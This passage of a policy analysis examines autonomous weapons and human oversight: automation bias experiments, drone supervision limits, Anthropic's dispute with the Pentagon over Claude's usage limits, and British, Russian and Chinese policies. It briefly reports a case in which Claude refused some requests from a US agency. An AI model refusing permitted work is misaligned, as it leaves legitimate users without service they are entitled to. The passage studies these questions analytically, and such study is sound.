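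By 26 November, the Pentagon had published none of its findings on the Iran school strike, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation was nearly complete, but that officials planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

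If the officials' account is right, a longer review would not necessarily have saved the school. An officer who spent ten minutes reading the same database would have found the same wrong label, much as the Patriot soldiers of 2003 saw a wrong classification on their screens. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs information from outside the record under review, and a minute with a recent satellite image might have been enough.

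### Experiments on following AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

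People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge become overconfident in AI, while those with more learn when to doubt it. But these rates include people who correctly changed a wrong answer, so they don't measure how often the advice misled participants.

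Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were about the same age and had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
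| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the civilians to follow bad advice, perhaps partly because they were better at the task. The civilians' practice scores were little better than chance, so they had reason to defer to an adviser. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

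The last row probably overstates how much people distrust good advice, though Kahn and colleagues read it as strong evidence of such distrust. The 516 trials with cadets nearly match the total number of easier rounds that came with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524), so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch.

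The experiments also leave out much of what makes approving an attack difficult. No lives were at stake, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points. Every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who receives a finished list of targets may never form an independent opinion and could be more easily misled than they were.

The effect of time pressure on automation bias is also uncertain. Participants in both experiments had less time in some rounds, but the time limit applied to their first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which they relied on it less.

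Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. Greater software accuracy can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen Maven identify hundreds of targets correctly may stop checking for mistakes.

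### Trust among future officers

Surveys of soldiers' attitudes also suggest some caution. Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of American military cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and a 2025 experiment by Lushenko in the US military. Some participants trusted AI in theory but took a "conservative" view of how armed forces should use and oversee it.

The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians, but also more worried about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Yet the groups scored almost the same on an overall index of trust from 0 to 1, with 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians.

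The cadets seem to have been more selective about when to trust advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The civilians made almost no distinction between the two. Officers may therefore supervise a system better if they know how well it performed in tests. But these attitudes concern AI in general, and a cadet willing to take its advice might still object to a weapon that attacks without approval.

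### How many drones one person can supervise

Planners can spread a list of fixed targets among many reviewers. It is harder to do this with a group of drones if the reason for using them is to save people. The limit depends on how often each drone asks for a decision and how long the decision takes:

number of drones = average time between requests from one drone / time per review

In a hypothetical case where each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to review it, one person can handle at most 600 / 20 = 30 drones. With a two-minute review, the limit falls to five. The real limit would be lower because requests do not arrive evenly. If three drones report targets at the same moment, even with 20-second reviews the supervisor does not start on the third target until 40 seconds later. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers more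 than 500 metres in that time.

Better software can let one person supervise more drones by reducing false alarms. If half the requests for approval concern tractors and decoys, drones that recognise these will send half as many requests, so the same person can supervise twice as many drones. Current software may not be good enough, since Maven correctly identifies only about 60 per cent of objects, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times.

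A force could also move the supervisor from in the loop, where the drones wait for approval, to on the loop, where they attack unless the supervisor stops them. This removes the wait but makes inattention more dangerous, because it can let a mistaken attack go ahead instead of only delaying an attack. The aircraft experiments do not show how well people would cope with either arrangement, because each participant dealt with one aircraft at a time.

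### Nominal approval and real control

Critics doubt that approval at this pace gives people much control. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' concern that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. If they are right, human approval causes little delay because it involves little thought. It may also protect a government politically, since officials can say that a person made every decision.

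Others think that armed forces can make approval more than nominal. Kahn and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that training helps. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, accepts that AI has cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. CSIS goes further and says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true if officers use the time they save on collecting data to examine the targets, but it will not be if their commanders use it to demand more targets.

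Better design could help as well. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thinks whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Software checks take little time, but officers may come to rely on them, as some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven.

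A minimum review time would be easier to enforce, but an officer can wait it out without looking at anything. It would work better with a specific task, such as confirming the date of the latest image or classifying the building before seeing the software's answer. O'Connor also cites Joseph Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, on the difficulty with all such measures, which is that armed forces adopt these systems to decide faster but have to slow down to verify their output.

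### What a stronger requirement costs

Slower review burdens some operations more than others. The table applies four review times to a campaign against 1,000 targets a day and to drones that each find a possible target every ten minutes.

| Review time per target | Officers on duty around the clock for 1,000 targets a day | Drones per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 30 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 5 |
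| 10 minutes | 7 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 42 | None: each drone would need six reviewers |

For bases and buildings that planners select before a war, even spending an hour on each target requires only 42 officers on duty. A strict requirement would cause little delay if the force had enough qualified people and started early. At Minab the authorities had reduced both the staff and the time, which was an organisational choice rather than an unavoidable effect of human approval.

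The same requirement is a much greater obstacle when targets move. A missile launcher that stays in place for five minutes will be gone before a ten-minute review ends. Even a 20-second review may be too long when missiles are incoming. A government that wants both careful approval and large groups of drones will have to employ many more supervisors, accept fewer attacks, or let commanders approve an area and a type of target in advance.

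Lavender and Maven both entered service with people still responsible for approving attacks, so that form of approval did not block them. A requirement that someone can meet with a short glance is unlikely to delay other weapons either. Requiring that people have enough time and independent information to reject a target could keep drone swarms out of some operations, at least until the swarms' software needs fewer human decisions.

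## Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons

Prospective buyers of the Super aEgis II gun turret asked its manufacturer for safeguards, and the company added a mode that needs human approval. In early 2026 the demand for safeguards came from a seller, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language model. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and excluded Anthropic from defence work when the company would not agree.

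### Two limits on Claude

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest first-hand account and sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

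That autumn, during talks about a new platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic's limit on weapons had required human control from the start, but it became an obstacle only when the Pentagon changed its terms.

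Anthropic's limit applied only to fully autonomous weapons, so it did not require a person to approve every attack by every weapon. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". It calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic would presumably have accepted a drone with terminal guidance, because a pilot chooses its target. It is less clear whether the definition covers a weapon with a human on the loop.

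### Reliability and principle

Amodei's main objection to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons was that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". He accepted that these weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. In an email of 15 January, he told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He objected to mass surveillance, by contrast, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

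Besides questioning the reliability of fully autonomous weapons, Amodei wrote that without proper oversight they could not exercise the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. In a January essay, he had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies and discussed autonomous weapons among the risks. Anthropic told the court that giving up its usage limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

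So the limit on weapons rested mostly on the state of the technology and partly on principle. Better models could in theory remove the limit, though they would not remove Article 36's legal argument. But Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test that Claude would have to meet, so Anthropic would have decided when the technology was good enough.

### The Pentagon's objections

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in the court's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei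 pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

Politically, the government argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not companies, decide how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that forces cannot plan with confidence if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

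The practical argument was that Claude might fail in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A ship's crew with a minute to stop a missile would not have time for such a call.

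Lin found little support for the memorandum. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department or its contractor, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department also has each new model tested before approving it. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits. By the summer, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

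### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The company received formal notices under two laws on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

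| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data or "otherwise" manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Designation suspended on 26 March | Request for suspension refused on 8 April |
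| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the other case had already conceded that the Pentagon could do so, and objected only to the use of a law against sabotage.

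The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive is irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". He also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

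The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its usage policy. Lin described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, whereas Katsas thought the company could enforce its terms through training. Both descriptions can be partly true, because Anthropic cannot switch off a delivered model but could train a model before delivery to refuse some tasks. Tests should reveal most such refusals, though perhaps not rare ones. Lin's order mentions a case from 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

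On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA) quotes the company's argument that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in Congress would bar the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

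### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

The president's June memorandum, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, set rules for all companies that supply AI for national security. The White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on. Companies may not make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

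As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract "for default", when a company has failed to meet its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that the exception allows the National Security Agency to keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

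Breaking Defense reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The memorandum prohibits the ability to block or disable a system, but it does not mention usage limits. A usage limit in a contract does not give a company that ability if the company cannot enforce it technically. Agencies could still treat such a limit as one of the "unnecessary barriers" to adoption that the memorandum directs them to remove.

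The memorandum also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures to allow quick adoption of models from several companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a hedge against any one supplier becoming a choke point. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms may find a ready alternative more useful than a ban on such terms.

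### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The prohibition in the published contract language is narrower. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

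The difference between the red line and the contract matters because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the clause may not prevent a weapon from selecting its own targets. OpenAI responded to a similar worry by saying that the contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, even if the government changes them later. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it probably does not. If so, the revised directive could change what OpenAI has agreed to.

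Besides the contract, OpenAI relied on how it would supply its models. It said it would provide them only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Cloud-only access makes some uses impractical, such as a drone that has to keep working under jamming. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable link, which could in principle receive targeting decisions from a data centre. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, which it can update, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. They oversee the software but do not necessarily approve attacks.

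OpenAI's arrangement seems to give it more technical power over a system in use than Anthropic has over a delivered copy of Claude. That power may conflict with NSPM-11 more directly than Anthropic's terms did, unless the government has approved it. Amodei nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that became public in March.

In July, OpenAI repeated that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's view that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". At Google, more than 100 workers asked in February for limits like Anthropic's on the military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a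 God complex* (2026). By May, eight AI companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. The White House *Fact Sheet* announcing that total does not give the agreements' terms on weapons.

### What depended on Claude

No autonomous weapon is publicly known to have relied on Claude. Amodei listed the military's uses of it as intelligence analysis, simulation, planning and cyber operations, and said that to Anthropic's knowledge the two limits had not slowed adoption. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's statements are consistent with it. The Pentagon wanted the right to decide for itself, but NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department said it had no intention of using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

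Large language models are also unlikely to be used in the weapons closest to deployment, such as Ukraine's drones, which run small, specialised models. A model like Claude could be more useful for coordinating many drones or planning their missions, but no source describes a programme that had to stop such work because of Anthropic's terms.

Michael complained in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those restrictions would affect far more projects than a limit on fully autonomous weapons. But according to the court's order, Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except its two limits, so Michael may have been describing older terms or reading the limits very broadly.

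The Pentagon quickly signed agreements with other suppliers. It signed with OpenAI on the day of the deadline and had its eight agreements within about three months. Removing Claude from its systems took longer. On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, and it used Claude in the Iran campaign in the meantime. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The new companies' models may still have needed months of security checks and adaptation. Anthropic's clearance for classified work had taken 18 months of vetting.

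The dispute therefore changed the Pentagon's suppliers and contract terms, but is not known to have changed any plan for a weapon. Excluding Anthropic may have caused more delay than the company's limit on weapons did. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had to redesign products containing Claude and that partnerships had frozen. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. These disruptions followed from the government's decision to cut off the company. The government could have kept using Claude under the old terms while it looked for a replacement.

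### Private limits and innovation

The Pentagon's supporters fear that suppliers will end up making defence policy. If every company wrote its own limits, a force using eight models could face eight sets of rules, and a mission might depend on how one company's lawyers interpreted theirs. Programme managers might avoid the best model because its owner could object later. The public also can't vote Anthropic out over its usage policy, as it could a president.

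Those who defend such limits reply that developers know where their models fail. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin that the government's measures could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. If a company can lose its defence business by admitting a weakness, others have a reason to keep quiet, and the Pentagon may not learn of a weakness until it appears in tests or in combat. Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, could afford the loss better than most. A small company that depends on the Pentagon would find it harder to refuse.

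A developer's knowledge of its model does not settle who should decide how much risk to accept. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but held that Anthropic did not have to supply a product it considered unsafe for a particular use. As long as the Pentagon can buy a comparable model elsewhere, one company's refusal does not give it control over defence policy. Refusal would come closer to giving companies that control if only one had a suitable model, or if all those with one refused.

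### How much one supplier can delay

A law applies to every supplier, but a contract term applies to only one. For a weapon that needs a language model, the earliest date on which the Pentagon can obtain a suitable one is:

T_model = the earliest, among all suppliers, of max(T_reliable, T_terms)

T_reliable is the date when a supplier's model works well enough, and T_terms is the date when the supplier permits the use. In a hypothetical case, money and trained units are ready, and two companies could supply the model.

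| Supplier | Reliable enough | Terms permit the use | Available to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2032 | 2032 |
| B | 2030 | Already | 2030 |

The Pentagon would buy from B and field the weapon in 2030. Without A's restriction it could have done so in 2029, so the restriction delays the weapon by one year. The delay would be the full three years only if B did not exist. If neither model became reliable until 2033, the restriction would cause no delay. The Pentagon was closer to depending on one supplier in early 2026 than it was by May, because Anthropic had been the first of the leading AI companies on the Pentagon's classified networks.

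On this test, Anthropic's term probably did not delay any autonomous weapon in 2026. No known weapon was on hold for lack of Claude, and if Amodei was right about reliability, removing the term would not have made one ready. The Pentagon would also have had to test such a weapon under Directive 3000.09, whatever the contract allowed.

The technical and political obstacles are hard to separate here because Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason for its limit, while the Pentagon saw the limit as a source of unreliability. A model that cannot recognise a target and one trained to refuse the task could both "fail to engage". The Pentagon can now test Amodei's claim with other companies' models. If it fields a reliable autonomous weapon using one within a year or two, then Anthropic's limit would probably have delayed deployment if the company had remained the only supplier. No such weapon appears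 to have been announced.

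## Britain's review of its rule on human involvement

At the end of May 2026, while the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that British ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. The Ministry of Defence's actual rule is looser and already lets some weapons attack without anyone's approval.

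### The rule of 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence set out the rule in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI. The rule requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry explained that a person could meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship might need defences that fire faster than a human can react, so live supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint".

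The ministry also repeated its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. But it now counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it attacks without context-appropriate human involvement, so the promise adds almost nothing to the rule. The table compares the rule with a stricter and a looser alternative.

| Use of a weapon | If a human must be in the loop | Under the 2022 rule | If human involvement were optional |
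|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles, within limits the crew has set | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| A missile searches a set area for tanks after launch | Prohibited | Allowed if the limits suit the place | Allowed |
| A drone hunts soldiers in a town, with no limit on area or time | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, unless the law of war forbids it |

The ministry did not specify which limits are enough, and decides case by case. British campaigners welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained about the lack of detail (Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*). Asked in Parliament how officers would know what was acceptable, Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, replied that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into practice (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).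 A ministry directive of November 2024 uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's position "vague to the point of meaninglessness" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, 2026).

### What changed in 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), which began in February, asked companies and others for evidence by 13 March. It focused on safety and operating regulations, from development and testing to deployment, and did not mention human involvement in targeting. It also invited examples of any other "process, policy or regulation" that added time or cost, so a company could have complained about the 2022 rule, but no such complaint appears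 to be public.

Al Carns, the armed forces minister in Keir Starmer's government, made the debate about targeting public. He told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the person "when required, because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He said his view was consistent with existing policy, and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

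Carns was largely right. The policy does not require a human in the loop, and the Brimstone missile's autonomous mode works much as he described. The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. That would change the policy, because the 2022 statement says there "must" be some human involvement. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that making it optional could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

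The government then changed over the summer. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts that John Healey resigned as defence secretary, Dan Jarvis succeeded him, Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis, and Andy Burnham became prime minister. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which Jarvis introduced, the UK Ministry of Defence promised new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use. These could eventually change the rule.

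Carns changed the tone of the discussion by openly defending the removal of the person, but the wording of the rule has so far stayed the same. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that by early December Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, had told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement". Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports that Goldie used the same phrase in November 2021, before the policy existed. In 2023 another minister, James Cartlidge, repeated it when a former cabinet minister asked him to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control (Anews' *UK minister* (2023)).

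### The argument from rivals' conduct

Carns's appeal to adversaries was not new. In 2024 the government told a House of Lords committee that its priority was to maximise military capability against potential adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible" (Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*). War on the Rocks also accepts that safeguards may put a force at a disadvantage against one that has none, although it wants Britain to adopt more of them. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

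1. Britain's likely enemies accept no requirement for human involvement.
2. Weapons that attack without a person are faster, or keep working when jamming cuts the link.
3. They choose targets accurately enough for this to be a military advantage.
4. Britain cannot get the same advantage while keeping its rule.
5. Keeping the rule therefore costs Britain speed, and perhaps a war.

The conclusion depends on all four preceding claims. Ukraine's experience with jamming supports the claim about speed and lost links, but the evidence for the other three is weaker.

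### What Russia and China say and do

In its papers for the Geneva talks, Russia has accepted in principle that humans should control autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to decide how and considers existing law sufficient. Its opposition weakened the outcome of the Geneva meeting in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Its armed forces have carried out tests over a Ukrainian city of drones that select their own targets. The Financial Times adds that Russia is thought to use Lancet loitering munitions to strike autonomously, though it is unclear how much humans are involved. Carns's description of adversaries fits Russia fairly well, because the principle Russia has accepted doesn't require an operator to do anything in particular.

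China draws a more formal distinction. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point during its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, surroundings and targets.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what humans expected.

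An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control and comply with the law of war, and people must be able to suspend it at any time.

The paper appears to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. If so, China has ruled out almost no weapon that an army would want, and a manufacturer could keep a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch. Some weapons fit neither category. The Russian drone that killed three people at the petrol station had no antenna, so nobody could have suspended it. But its software limited it to attacking certain types of object, so it was arguably not indiscriminate in China's sense.

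China's leaders also have reasons to want control over autonomous weapons. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, political officers share authority with commanders, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior generals. A weapon that could start a clash without orders would be dangerous for such leaders. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

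Distrust of officers could also make autonomy attractive, because a machine cannot refuse an order and a force that uses machines needs fewer officers. The Party mainly wants to control who can start an attack. Once the leadership has ordered an attack, the Party may care much less whether software chooses the individual targets.

There is less public evidence about Chinese weapons than about Russian ones. Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. The advertisements do not show how well the drones work or whether Chinese forces use them autonomously. China may well accept fewer limits than Britain in practice, but British ministers have published no evidence that it accepts no limits at all, and its public position does not show this either.

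### When removing the person helps

Whether autonomy gives an advantage depends on how many targets a force loses while waiting for approval and how many mistakes the software makes without it. Suppose 100 drones each find one possible target, and half of the 100 are real. Without approval, the drones attack them all. With human approval, 60 are still within reach when the answer comes, 30 of them real. The people reviewing them judge nine out of ten correctly, so they approve attacks on 27 real targets and 3 wrong ones. Under heavy jamming, only 20 of the requests for approval get an answer in time, and again half of those targets are real. If every attack hits, the results are:

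| Situation | Real targets hit | Wrong targets hit | Drones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, link mostly works | 27 | 3 | 70 |
| Approval, heavy jamming | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| No approval, in either case | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With a working link, the force that waits hits 23 fewer real targets and 47 fewer wrong ones, and it keeps 70 drones for later attacks. Under heavy jamming, it hits 41 fewer real targets and 49 fewer wrong ones. A commander with plenty of drones may accept wasting some on decoys, but should not accept hitting civilians or friendly troops. The figures are invented, but they show that the case for removing the person is strongest where links fail and few people other than the enemy are in the area.

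Wartime conditions can also make the software less reliable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that software trained in one environment will make confident mistakes in another. Enemies can make this worse with jamming, corrupted training data or objects that mislead the software. ARI does not think a supervisor with a stop button solves the problem, partly because of automation bias.

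An accident in Latvia may be an example. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility there, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, the Latvian military discussed the theory that the drones, which were meant for a Russian oil facility, had locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. Nobody has publicly confirmed this theory. If it is right, jamming, which gave Ukraine a reason to want autonomy, also contributed to its drones striking a friendly country.

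Britain may be able to keep its rule and still benefit from autonomy where it works. The 2022 rule allows automatic defence against missiles, and probably allows a missile to search for ships or tanks within a suitable area. It becomes a disadvantage when commanders know too little about the enemy's position to set narrow limits, for example in a fast-moving land war with most communication links jammed. A rival that accepts more mistakes could then attack while British forces had to wait. Whether this would decide a war also depends on other things, such as stocks of weapons, so the argument supports making a narrow exception to the rule rather than dropping it.

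### How beliefs about rivals speed deployment

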